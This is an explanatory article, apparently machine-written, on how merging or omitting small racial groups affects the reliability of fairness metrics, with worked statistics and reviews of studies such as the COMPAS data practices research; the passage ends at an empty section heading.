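# Small racial groups in fairness analysis: merging or omitting categories to obtain reliable comparisons

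## Racial categories, fairness metrics and the problem of small groups

A fairness analysis compares how a system treats different groups of people. The system may be a hate speech filter, a depression screening tool, or a lender's rule for approving loans. The analyst calculates the same metrics for each group and measures the differences between groups. In the United States the groups are often racial and ethnic, and some are small. A dataset with thousands of White records may hold only a few dozen from Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Metrics calculated from so few records are unreliable, so analysts often merge the small group with others, put it under "Other", or leave it out. Any of these choices can change the size of the disparity the analysis reports.

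### Measuring a system group by group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one overall figure. In an invented example, a screening tool checks the records of 5,000 people and flags some as likely to have a certain illness. Doctors then examine all 5,000, so the analyst knows who has the illness.

| Group | People | Ill, flagged | Ill, not flagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged |
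|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 640 | 160 | 320 | 2,880 |
| B | 980 | 196 | 84 | 105 | 595 |
| C | 20 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table (or confusion matrix) because it tabulates the system's decisions against the truth, which separates the different kinds of mistake the system makes.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision or label, here the flag. In group A, the tool flagged 640 + 320 = 960 of 4,000 people, or 24%. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives (here, people who are ill) that the tool flagged, which for group A is 640 of 800, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flagged, which for group A is 320 of 3,200, or 10%. The max–min gap is a metric's highest group value minus its lowest.

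| Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 30.7% | 70% | 15% |
| C | 30.0% | 60% | 20% |
| Max–min gap | 6.7 points | 20 points | 10 points |

The column that matters depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag leads to treatment, a low true positive rate means that many ill people go without it. If a flag leads a moderator to delete a post, the false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that are wrongly deleted. An analyst can compute the selection rate without knowing which flags were correct, but it is the easiest rate to misread. Illness is more common in group B (280 of 980 people) than in group A (800 of 4,000), so even a tool that made no mistakes would have a selection gap of 8.6 percentage points, larger than that of the flawed tool in the example.

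Many studies combine the two error columns into one number, the equalized odds difference, which measures how far groups differ in true and false positive rates and is 0 when they do not differ. Some analysts take the larger of the two gaps, which gives 20 points for this table, and others take the average, which gives 15. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

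Group C has 20 people, but only the five who are ill count towards its true positive rate. Five is therefore the effective denominator, the number of records used to calculate the rate. If the tool had caught one more of the five, group C's rate would have been 80%, the same as group A's, and the max–min gap would have halved. The overall true positive rate has the opposite problem, because group C barely affects it. The rate for all 5,000 people is 77.3%, and it would have been 77.1% if the tool had missed every ill person in group C.

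### Where the categories come from

The racial categories in US datasets come mostly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics. Its Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 sets the minimum categories that federal agencies must use whenever they collect data on race and ethnicity, and surveys, benefit forms and civil rights reports all follow it. OMB (2024) describes the categories as sociopolitical constructs that are not meant to be biological. Their merits are disputed.

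OMB issued the first version of Directive No. 15 in 1977, largely because agencies needed consistent data to enforce civil rights laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), that version had four racial categories: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. It placed people of mixed descent in the category that best matched how their community saw them. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two. Until then, the published figures for the combined category had mostly reflected the much larger Asian population, which obscured Pacific Islanders. The 1997 revisions also let people choose more than one race, starting with the 2000 census.

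Under both versions, forms asked whether a person was Hispanic or Latino, and then asked their race in a separate question. The separation is logical, since a Hispanic person can be of any race, but many Hispanic respondents found no listed race that they recognised as theirs. According to OMB, 43.5% of Hispanic respondents in the 2020 census either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone.

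The two-question format also requires analysts to combine two answers into the single group column that a fairness table usually has, and readers easily miss this choice. OMB notes that in most civil rights reporting, the Hispanic answer overrides the race answer, so a Black Hispanic woman counts only as Hispanic and "Black" means "Black and not Hispanic". Other analysts may ignore the Hispanic question and use race alone, which spreads Hispanic people across White, Black and the other categories. The false positive rates that two studies report for "White" users can therefore cover rather different populations.

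The 2024 revision combined the two questions into one. People may select as many answers as apply, and a single answer such as "Hispanic or Latino" is complete by itself. Six of the seven minimum categories carry over from the earlier standard: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native. The revision added the seventh, Middle Eastern or North African, for people the earlier standard counted as White.

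Agencies must also collect more detailed data unless OMB grants an exemption. Under "Asian", for example, a form offers Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, with space for another group. Broad categories such as "Asian" are coarse groups, and the narrower ones inside them are granular groups. A more granular analysis has more small groups.

Some people do not choose a new category even when an outsider might expect them to. Before the revision, the Census Bureau tested the questions on a national sample of 1.2 million housing units. When the form included a Middle Eastern or North African box, 79.0% of Armenian respondents chose White and 12.6% chose the new category, while no Somali respondents chose it. An analyst who recodes old data by country of origin to match the new categories will therefore put some people in categories they would not have chosen.

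### The standard in late 2026

The 2024 standard is formally in force. OMB (2025) confirmed this when it moved the deadline for agencies to make their existing data collections comply from March to 28 September 2029. OMB (2026) gave agencies until 28 March 2027 to submit their compliance plans.

The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), a notice of 11 May 2026 reversed this plan, and the survey will keep the 1997 categories. In September, the Census Bureau (2026) proposed not asking about race in the 2030 census, arguing that a count for dividing up seats in Congress "should be colorblind".

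The proposal would not end federal collection of race data. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the American Community Survey and other surveys could still ask about race, and that the Census Bureau could take demographic data from existing government records. The Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts from those records. The proposal had drawn more than 100,000 comments by the start of November, shortly before the 2 November deadline. The administration must give Congress a list of question topics by 1 April 2027. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) predicts legal challenges and notes that a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

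Data in the 1997 and 2024 formats will coexist for years, so an analyst may find the same Egyptian American recorded as White in one file and as Middle Eastern or North African in another.

### Other times, other countries

*Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity*, by Jones, Jensen and two Census Bureau colleagues, shows that the race question has differed in some way at every US census since 1790. The first census had three categories: free White people, all other free persons, and slaves. The census added "Chinese" in 1870 and "Japanese" in 1890. It listed "Mexican" as a race in 1930. It added "Korean" in 1920, dropped it in 1950 and restored it in 1970.

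Racial categories also differ between countries. Canada's census form lists South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, West Asian, Korean and Japanese as separate answers, alongside White, Black, Arab and Latin American, and has a separate question for Indigenous people. An analyst comparing Canadian results with American ones that report only "Asian" has to merge several of the Canadian groups, whatever their size.

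OMB wants people to report their own race wherever possible, and otherwise accepts a relative's answer, a match to existing records or an observer's judgement. Researchers who study social media often have none of these, so they use an inferred label, meaning a race or ethnicity that a person or program has guessed from a user's text, name, photo or location.

### "Other" and "Unknown"

Most lists of categories end with a residual category, a catch-all such as "Other" for people whom the listed categories do not fit. It can be large. Congress has required the census to offer "Some Other Race" since 2005, chiefly for Hispanic people who did not see themselves in the official races. By 2020 it was the second largest racial group in the country after White, counting everyone who fell into it alone or in combination with another race.

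Someone whose race is recorded as "Don't know", "Declined", "Unknown" or blank may belong to any group on the list, including the largest, unlike someone who chose "Other" to indicate that the listed options do not fit. Answering is nearly always voluntary on federal forms, but OMB does not let agencies offer a "prefer not to respond" box, so a refusal tends to look the same as an oversight.

### Twenty people among 5,000

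In the invented example, the analyst has to do something about group C.

Reporting group C separately lets readers compare its 60% with group A's 80%, but one patient could have shifted group C's figure by 20 points. Merging means recoding two or more categories into one while keeping all the records. It gives a more stable figure because the denominator is larger, but readers can no longer see how the tool performed for group C. Omitting means removing the group's records or leaving its result out of the report. It avoids publishing an unreliable figure but leaves readers with no evidence about those 20 people.

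National census offices have also merged and omitted racial groups. The US government reported "White", "Negro" and "Other Race" in its tables from the 1970 census, and combined American Indian, Japanese, Chinese and Filipino people in the last category, although the census form had recorded them separately. Australia counted Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders in its censuses but excluded them from the official population totals until 1971, as Jones and colleagues describe.

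OMB's current rules require federal agencies to publish as much information on race and ethnicity as they can, but to withhold data where publication would breach their policies on data quality or privacy. OMB says small samples are often "the primary barrier to publication of data for specific groups" because they reduce precision, make differences between groups harder to detect, and raise the risk that someone will recognise an individual in the data. If an agency has to combine categories to reach a minimum sample size, it should name the groups in the combined category's label rather than call it "other", so that readers can at least see which groups were combined.

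A group's size also depends partly on how the analyst counts people who chose more than one race. One method counts them in every group they named. Another moves them all into a single "Multiracial" category, which OMB warns can remove over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander from those groups. So the analyst may have created part of the shortage before deciding whether to merge or omit groups.

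If the analyst omits group C, the overall true positive rate barely changes, from 77.3% to 77.4%, but the max–min gap falls from 20 points to 10. The extra 10 points may be due to which five ill people from group C happened to be in the data, or the tool may really miss ill people in that group more often than in any other. The table alone is not enough to tell which.

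## Why small groups give unreliable fairness results

Suppose the invented screening tool really catches 80% of ill people in group C, the same share as in group A. With only five ill people in the data, there is a 26% chance that it catches three or fewer of them. If it really catches only 40%, there is a 32% chance that it catches three or more. The result in the table, three out of five, would therefore be unsurprising at either rate.

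### The standard error of a rate

Statisticians describe this uncertainty by treating the people in the data as a sample from a larger population. Let p be the true rate in that population, for example the share of all ill people in the group whom the tool would flag. Each of the n ill people in the sample counts as 1 if the tool flags them and 0 if it does not, and a variable of this kind has variance p(1 − p). If the n people are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the number of people flagged has variance np(1 − p). The rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is the square root:

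standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Analysts do not know the true p, so they use the observed rate instead. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many records. The same rule holds for a group's average score on any measure, as *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) proves for a study of hate speech classifiers.

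The n in the formula is the effective denominator. For group C's true positive rate it is five, which gives a standard error of 22 percentage points. An analyst who mistakenly used all 20 members of the group would get 11 points and think the estimate was twice as precise as it is.

### The Wilson interval

The textbook 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. For group C this gives 17% to 103%, although a rate cannot exceed 100%. The method also fails when the tool catches everyone or no one, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Both problems come from approximating the count with a normal distribution, which works badly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that approximation in tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred datapoints,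 and many racial groups in fairness studies are far smaller.

The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every candidate true rate p for which the observed rate r lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the candidate p instead of from r. Solving that condition for p gives the two ends of the interval, where z is 1.96:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

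The ends never fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging models, use this interval for true positive rates and similar figures. For the invented tool it gives:

| Group | Ill people | True positive rate | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80% | 1.4 points | 77% to 83% |
| B | 280 | 70% | 2.7 points | 64% to 75% |
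| C | 5 | 60% | 21.9 points | 23% to 88% |

The data support a difference between groups A and B, but group C's interval contains the rates of both. Group C's false positive rate is slightly more reliable because it is based on 15 healthy people, but its interval still runs from 7% to 45%.

### Three people with depression

Published studies sometimes draw conclusions from even fewer people. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared two kinds of language model that detect depression from transcripts of clinical interviews. One was Mental-RoBERTa, a small model that its developers had trained on mental health text and the researchers trained further on the interviews. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose prompt included one to five labelled examples.

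By race, they reported that 9 of 51 African American participants had depression, as did 3 of 28 Hispanic participants and 21 of 78 White participants. With only three Hispanic participants who had depression, the true positive rate for that group in a single pass over the data can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a model identifies one of the three, the Wilson interval runs from 6% to 79%. If it identifies none, the interval runs from 0% to 56%.

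The published rates look more finely graded than that because they are averages. For Mental-RoBERTa, Junias and colleagues split the participants into five parts, or folds, tested the model on each in turn and averaged the results. With only three Hispanic participants with depression, at least two folds had none, and the true positive rate in those folds is zero divided by zero. The paper does not explain how they handled these folds in the average, but they cannot have counted them as zeros, because one version of the model has an average of exactly 1.00.

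| Version of Mental-RoBERTa | Hispanic true positive rate | White true positive rate | "Equalized odds", Hispanic and White | Hispanic balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Fairness-regularized loss | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The second and third versions used training rules meant to reduce disparities. The worst-group loss focuses on whichever group the model currently handles worst, and the fairness-regularized loss penalizes differences between groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of healthy people the model correctly leaves unflagged.

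The "equalized odds" column uses the paper's own formula, 1 minus the absolute difference between the two true positive rates. A score of 1 means no difference, the reverse of the usual equalized odds difference, and the formula ignores false positives. The third version is almost perfectly fair on this scale, but mainly in the sense that it flags nearly everyone. Its balanced accuracy of 0.58 and true positive rate of 1.00 imply that it also flagged about 84% of the Hispanic participants who did not have depression, or roughly 21 out of 25. It flagged White participants without depression about as often.

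Junias and colleagues concluded that both training rules "significantly improved" the detection of depression among Hispanic participants, and that large language models did better than Mental-RoBERTa, particularly for underrepresented groups such as Hispanic people. The second conclusion depends on which version of Mental-RoBERTa is used for comparison. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 for Hispanic participants, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary Mental-RoBERTa and 0.78 for the version with the worst-group loss. In each case, the true positive rate, which makes up half of balanced accuracy, comes from the same three people.

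The significance tests do not solve this problem. Junias and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini 20 times with different examples and found that balanced accuracy differed between the three racial groups (p < 0.001). The test's degrees of freedom correspond to 60 observations, 20 runs for each of the three groups, so it shows that the differences are larger than the variation between runs. It cannot show whether another three Hispanic people with depression would give a similar result. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing records at random from the existing data, would not have helped much either. If a model misses all three people, every redrawn sample also consists of misses, and the interval for the detection rate runs from zero to zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples.

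Junias and colleagues rebalanced the data by gender but not by race, because with only three Hispanic cases, rebalancing by race would have left too little data to train on. They list this shortage among the study's limitations but don't mention it in the abstract when they report the finding about Hispanic participants.

The paper also does not account for 27 participants in its analysis by race. It reports 184 people after removing five whose race was missing, but the three racial groups add up to 157. The other 27 may have belonged to smaller racial groups that the study dropped. The analysis by gender, which covers nearly the same people, includes 42 participants with depression, while the three racial groups include 33. The missing 27 may therefore have included around nine people with depression, three times as many as the Hispanic group.

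### How many records a comparison needs

An analyst can work out beforehand how many records it would take to detect a given difference. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups do not differ and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The second figure is the test's power. For two groups of equal size with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is approximately:

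n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each group needs about 290 records to tell a rate of 20% from one of 30%. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Medical Research Council's CBU in Cambridge, lists 295. Larger differences need far fewer records. The table lists 83 per group for comparing 20% with 40%, and 40 per group for comparing 20% with 50%.

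If the rates are true positive rates, all 290 records have to be actual positives. At the depression rate that Junias and colleagues found, an analyst would have to interview about 2,700 Hispanic people to find 290 with depression. Detecting the gap in the invented example, 60% against 80%, would require 83 ill people per group, but group C has five.

Having one very large group helps only up to a point. Unlimited White records would remove the uncertainty in the White rate, but not in the smaller group's rate. Telling 20% from 30% would still take about 125 to 165 records from the smaller group, depending on which of the two rates it has. If the analyst collects more data in the same proportions, most of the new records will come from the large group, whose rate is already precise.

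### Upward bias in the max–min gap

Random error can make a single group's rate too high or too low, but it tends to make the max–min gap, the highest rate minus the lowest, too large. This is because the highest rate is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, and the lowest is more likely to be an underestimate.

If six groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 20%, the true gap between them is zero. But each observed rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the highest and lowest observed rates differ by about 14 points on average. The average gap is about 6 points with two groups of 50 and about 17 with ten. Merging the six groups into two groups of 150 reduces the expected gap to below 4 points. So when a study merges small groups and reports a smaller disparity, some of the reduction may come from lower sampling error. Merging can also remove real disparities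 from the results.

The observed gap is biased upward even when the groups' true rates differ. Suppose the invented tool's true positive rate is 80% in groups A and C and 70% in group B, so the true gap is 10 points. Groups A and B are large enough that their observed rates will stay close to the true ones. Group C's observed rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The observed gap is 10 points if that rate is 80%, 20 points if it is 60%, and 30 points if it is 100%, because group C then has the highest rate. The expected gap is about 20 points. The table shows the same gap, which an analyst could easily take as a sign that the tool fails group C. The equalized odds difference is liable to overstate the gap further, since analysts often take the larger of two gaps that are already too large.

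In the extreme case, a group has one member. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) describes an algorithm that sorts records evenly into two clusters. A group with a single record is all in one cluster, so it looks completely segregated, however good the clustering is. The paper's remedy is to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the data, which stabilises the result but comes close to omitting very small groups. Group C's true positive rate, for example, is 17 points below the overall rate, but the group makes up 0.4% of the data, so its weighted shortfall would be less than a tenth of a point.

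### Correcting the bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the max–min gap. They proved that several of them are too high on average, and found the same for all six in simulations that divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. The summaries rose with the number of groups, even when the total number of people and the true differences stayed the same. A model can therefore look less fair across 20 granular groups than across six coarse ones purely because the groups are smaller.

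Lum and colleagues could calculate the size of the bias for one of the six summaries, the variance of the group rates. The expected observed variance is the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors. They therefore estimate those squared standard errors and subtract their average from the observed variance, replacing a negative result with zero.

They also found that using the ordinary bootstrap to put an interval around the corrected variance brings the bias back. The observed rates already contain random error, and resampling the records adds more. Their "double-corrected" variance subtracts both errors. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups of between 10 and 90 people. When all the groups had the same true rate, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected and single-corrected variances contained the true value in none of 1,000 datasets, while the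 double-corrected intervals contained it in 99.3%. When the true rates differed, the intervals contained the true value in 10% of datasets for the uncorrected variance, 60% for the single-corrected and 93% for the double-corrected.

The correction can overturn a finding on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 census database, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. White people made up 86% of the test data. The group that the dataset labels American Indian and Eskimo made up 0.9%, or about 130 people, and only the high earners among them count towards a true positive rate. The ordinary method indicated a clear disparity in true positive rates by race, but the double-corrected interval included zero. The data were therefore too few to rule out that the model worked equally well for every race, though they did not establish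 that it did.

The single correction protects an analyst from reporting a false disparity, but one very small group can add enough noise to hide a real difference between two large ones. In the invented example, the variance of the three true positive rates (80%, 70% and 60%) is 0.010. The average squared standard error is 0.016, nearly all of it from group C, so the corrected disparity is zero. Yet the 10-point difference between A and B is more than three times its standard error, and without group C the corrected variance would be clearly above zero. The variance also does not show which group is worse off, so the analyst still needs the separate rates and their intervals.

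### Testing many groups at once

Six groups make 15 pairs. If all six have the same true rate and the analyst tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is more than a third. Testing only the pair with the largest gap does not avoid the problem, because the analyst has to compare all 15 pairs to find that one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 15 tests then has to reach the 0.33% level, and the number of records needed to tell 20% from 30% rises from about 290 to about 530 per group. Sutariya and Petersen warn that testing every pair of subgroups is likely to find nothing even where the differences matter. Their toolbox instead compares each group with people outside it, so six racial groups require six tests. It also uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a less strict variant.

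Other audits tolerate some false alarms and limit their share among the flagged groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The analyst sorts the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen level, and flags the first k groups. As *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out, if no group has a real disparity, every flag is false, so the procedure limits the chance of flagging any group at all. The guarantee in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* assumes that no one belongs to two groups and that no group's share of the population is close to zero. Racial data can violate both assumptions, because a group may be very small and because groups overlap when an analyst counts multiracial people in every group they named.

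All of these procedures assume that the groups do not differ and look for evidence against that assumption. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares this "optimist's" starting point with a "pessimist's", which assumes the model is unfair until the data show otherwise. With a very small group, either assumption is hard to reject, so the conclusion depends on which one the analyst started with. Tests designed for small groups, covered in a later section, make better use of the records but cannot remove this difficulty.

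### Large gaps with few patients behind them

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied how the size of a disparity relates to the strength of the evidence for it across a whole audit. They generated synthetic patient records for 16 diseases, trained models to predict each disease, and compared error rates between groups of patients, dividing the patients in 15 ways, such as by race, income or age. They measured the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between any two groups. For each division, they also calculated the smallest gap they could reliably detect by solving the sample size formula for the gap, given the number of actual positives in the smallest group.

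| Division | Groups | Positives in smallest group | Equalized odds difference | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 14 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.02 | not tested |
| Race | 5 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 2 | 123 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 4 | 30 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The largest gaps had the weakest support. Dividing patients by both race and insurance gave an average difference of 70 points, but the smallest group had only about three positives. By the formula, a gap would have to exceed 100 points to be detected reliably, which is impossible. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test the combined divisions and did not present those gaps as findings. Dividing by race alone produced a larger gap than dividing by food security, but the gap was significant for fewer diseases. An analyst who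 ranks disparities by size alone will tend to put the divisions with the smallest groups near the top, and may overlook smaller but well-supported differences between large groups.

The opposite mistake would be to call the models fair by age because the age gap was not significant for any disease. The data could not reliably detect an age gap below 33 points. By this measure, 12 of the 15 divisions had too few positives to reliably detect gaps of the size they showed. That count slightly overstates the problem, since seven of the 12 still had a significant gap for all 16 diseases, partly because the formula treats both groups in a comparison as if they were as small as the smallest one. The records are synthetic, so the sizes of the gaps describe the simulation and not any real population, but the arithmetic linking group size to evidence would be the same in real data.

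### Verdicts that depend on one or two records

Audits often end in a verdict, such as a pass if the gap is at most 5 points. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested how stable such verdicts are when only the way the computer runs the trained model changes and the data stay the same. For example, they stored the model's numbers with fewer digits, as companies often do to save money. The tasks were predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

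Zhang and Chu sorted 60 pass-or-fail verdicts by whether the 95% interval for the gap contained the 5-point criterion. Applying settings of the kind companies use changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the criterion and none of the other 43. However, they made this split after seeing the results, and the interval did no better than distance from the criterion, since the 17 gaps closest to 5 points include the same six verdicts. At a different decision threshold, they found one changed verdict whose interval had excluded 5 points. The pattern still fits the statistics of small groups, which tend to have wide intervals. A wide interval is more likely to contain the criterion, and a verdict is uncertain when its interval does.

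Three of the six changes involved the mortgage data's "Joint" category, which covers applications whose two applicants differ in sex or ethnicity. All three disappear if the analyst leaves that category out, so the choice of categories affected these verdicts as much as the computer settings did.

In the hospital data, a language model flagged 11 of 43 readmissions of Hispanic patients and 200 of 1,731 readmissions of Caucasian patients. A slightly less precise number format lowered the counts to 10 and 199. With a common test and a Bonferroni correction, the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.109, so the racial gap was no longer significant. Nearly all of the change came from one Hispanic record, because one fewer flag among 1,731 Caucasian readmissions barely changes that group's rate. The 43 Hispanic readmissions also provide less evidence than 43 independent records would, because they came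 from 38 patients and two stays by the same person are not independent. Fisher's exact test, which does not use the normal approximation, gave a corrected p-value of 0.080 for the original counts, so by that test the gap was not significant even before the format changed.

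## How analysts decide which groups to merge or omit

In Zhang and Chu's mortgage data, leaving out one category removed three of the six changed verdicts. Researchers routinely make choices like this, usually before they calculate any fairness metric, and few explain why.

### Six racial groups in the COMPAS data

To find out how common these choices are, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 142 publications on fair machine learning. They looked closely at studies of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS for racial bias and published its data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The data became one of the most popular test cases in fairness research. The main file has 7,214 records in six racial categories:

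| Group | Records | Share of file | Recorded as reoffending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,696 | 51.2% | 1,901 |
| Caucasian | 2,454 | 34.0% | 966 |
| Hispanic | 637 | 8.8% | 232 |
| Other | 377 | 5.2% | 133 |
| Asian | 32 | 0.4% | 9 |
| Native American | 18 | 0.2% | 10 |

The last column gives the denominator for the true positive rate, which is nine for Asian defendants and ten for Native American defendants. Some researchers use a shorter version of the file, which has 6,172 records and only 11 Native American defendants in total.

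Simson and colleagues found 69 publications that used the COMPAS data. Ten gave too little information to reconstruct how they had handled the race column. Of the other 59 publications, 38 omitted groups, 20 merged them and one kept all six. Fifty-three ended up with two groups. The most common choice was to keep African-American and Caucasian defendants and delete everyone else. Only the publication that kept all six groups had Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

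Small group sizes only partly explain why analysts omit groups. Keeping only African-American and Caucasian defendants removes 1,064 people, of whom only 50 are Asian or Native American and 637 are Hispanic. Because 232 Hispanic defendants are recorded as reoffending, the standard error of the group's true positive rate is at most 3.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from a rate of 30% in a much larger group, so concern about reliability alone would not justify omitting Hispanic defendants.

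Merging can produce an odd comparison group. One strategy Simson and colleagues describe recodes the file into "African-American" and "Other". The new "Other" has 3,518 people, 70% of them White. A reader who knows the original file could easily confuse this group with the original "Other" category, which has 377 people.

Readers often can't check these choices. Of the 262 experiments with a prediction task in the publications Simson and colleagues reviewed, 23 lacked the information needed to tell which protected attributes (characteristics such as race or sex) the researchers had used. Only 39% of all the experiments came with source code. Even a documented choice may be wrong. Of 22 publications using another popular dataset, German Credit, 10 reported extracting applicants' sex from a column that does not contain it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that researchers had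 used ProPublica's files as they were, apparently without looking closely for processing errors.

The review covers publications up to 2021. Simson and colleagues also checked a set of papers from 2023 and found much the same practices, although many researchers had by then adopted Folktables, a newer collection of census data.

### Model rankings in the Bank Marketing experiment

Simson and colleagues then tested whether choices of this kind affect results. They used Bank Marketing, a dataset of sales calls by a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict whether a client will open a long-term deposit. Nine publications in their collection had used it, in seven different ways. Some used a longer version of the file and others a shorter one. Most used age as the protected attribute, while others used job or marital status. Those that used age divided clients into two age groups in three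 different ways.

The researchers recreated all seven versions and trained 13 models on each. For each version, they ranked the models by F1 score and separately by equalized odds difference, averaging the results over ten random splits of the data. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When models were ranked by F1 score, the average correlation between versions of the data was 0.747, so an analyst would choose roughly the same models whichever version they used. When models were ranked by equalized odds difference, a measure of fairness, the average correlation was only 0.04. The second-fairest model in one version was the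 second least fair in another. Rankings of algorithms designed to reduce disparities were also unstable.

Part of the contrast is unsurprising. A model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single people alike, so fairness rankings should change when the protected attribute does. The F1 score is calculated without the protected attribute, which makes its rankings steadier. The models also differed less in equalized odds difference than in F1 score, with an average spread of 0.10 between the highest and lowest model, against 0.20, and random error reorders models more easily when their scores are close. The average of 0.04 therefore combines the effect of switching to a different attribute with the effect of coding the same attribute differently, whereas an analyst who merges groups changes only the coding.

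The bank's data do not include race, so the experiment did not vary it. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to distrust a paper's claim that one model is fairer than another when the paper does not explain how the groups were formed.

### The reasons analysts give

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers from FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. Few of the papers described how the researchers had chosen their racial categories, and even fewer justified the choice. Abdu and colleagues also found that the categories often followed legal ones, but that the values of academic computer science influenced them just as much.

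When analysts give a reason, they often say that models become unstable when a group is very small. For example, a study of 88 people might include 78 White, four Black, three Asian and two Hispanic participants and one Native American. An analyst might fit a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of an outcome such as depression. If both Hispanic participants have depression, the model fits the data best when the estimated effect of being Hispanic is infinite. The software then returns an enormous estimate with an enormous standard error, or fails to produce a result. Splitting the data into training and test sets causes another problem, because if the only Native American participant is in the test set, the model is trained on nobody from that group.

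Analysts can avoid these failures by merging the ten people into one group, such as "non-White" or "PoC" (people of colour). The software will then produce an answer, but the comparison is still between 78 people and ten. For rates near 50%, the true difference would have to be about 47 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A non-significant result would therefore be very weak evidence that the rates are equal, especially for any single group within the merged category.

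Analysts also merge or omit groups because researchers developed many fairness methods for two groups. A training rule may penalise the difference between group A's rate and group B's. Six groups form 15 pairs, so the researcher has to decide whether to penalise the largest difference, the average or something else. Papers often present the two-group version "for notational convenience", implying that the method extends easily to more groups. Simson and colleagues want researchers to state whether it does, and reviewers to require that statement.

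Analysts also choose groups for convenience. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with published results has to use the same groups as the earlier papers, which for COMPAS nearly always means two groups. Simson and colleagues speculate that two-group methods and this benchmarking habit both contribute to the pattern. They also note that the omitted groups are always the smaller ones, which suggests an unstated concern about statistical reliability. Some analysts merge groups for a separate reason, to protect people's privacy.

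### The cut-off of 30 records

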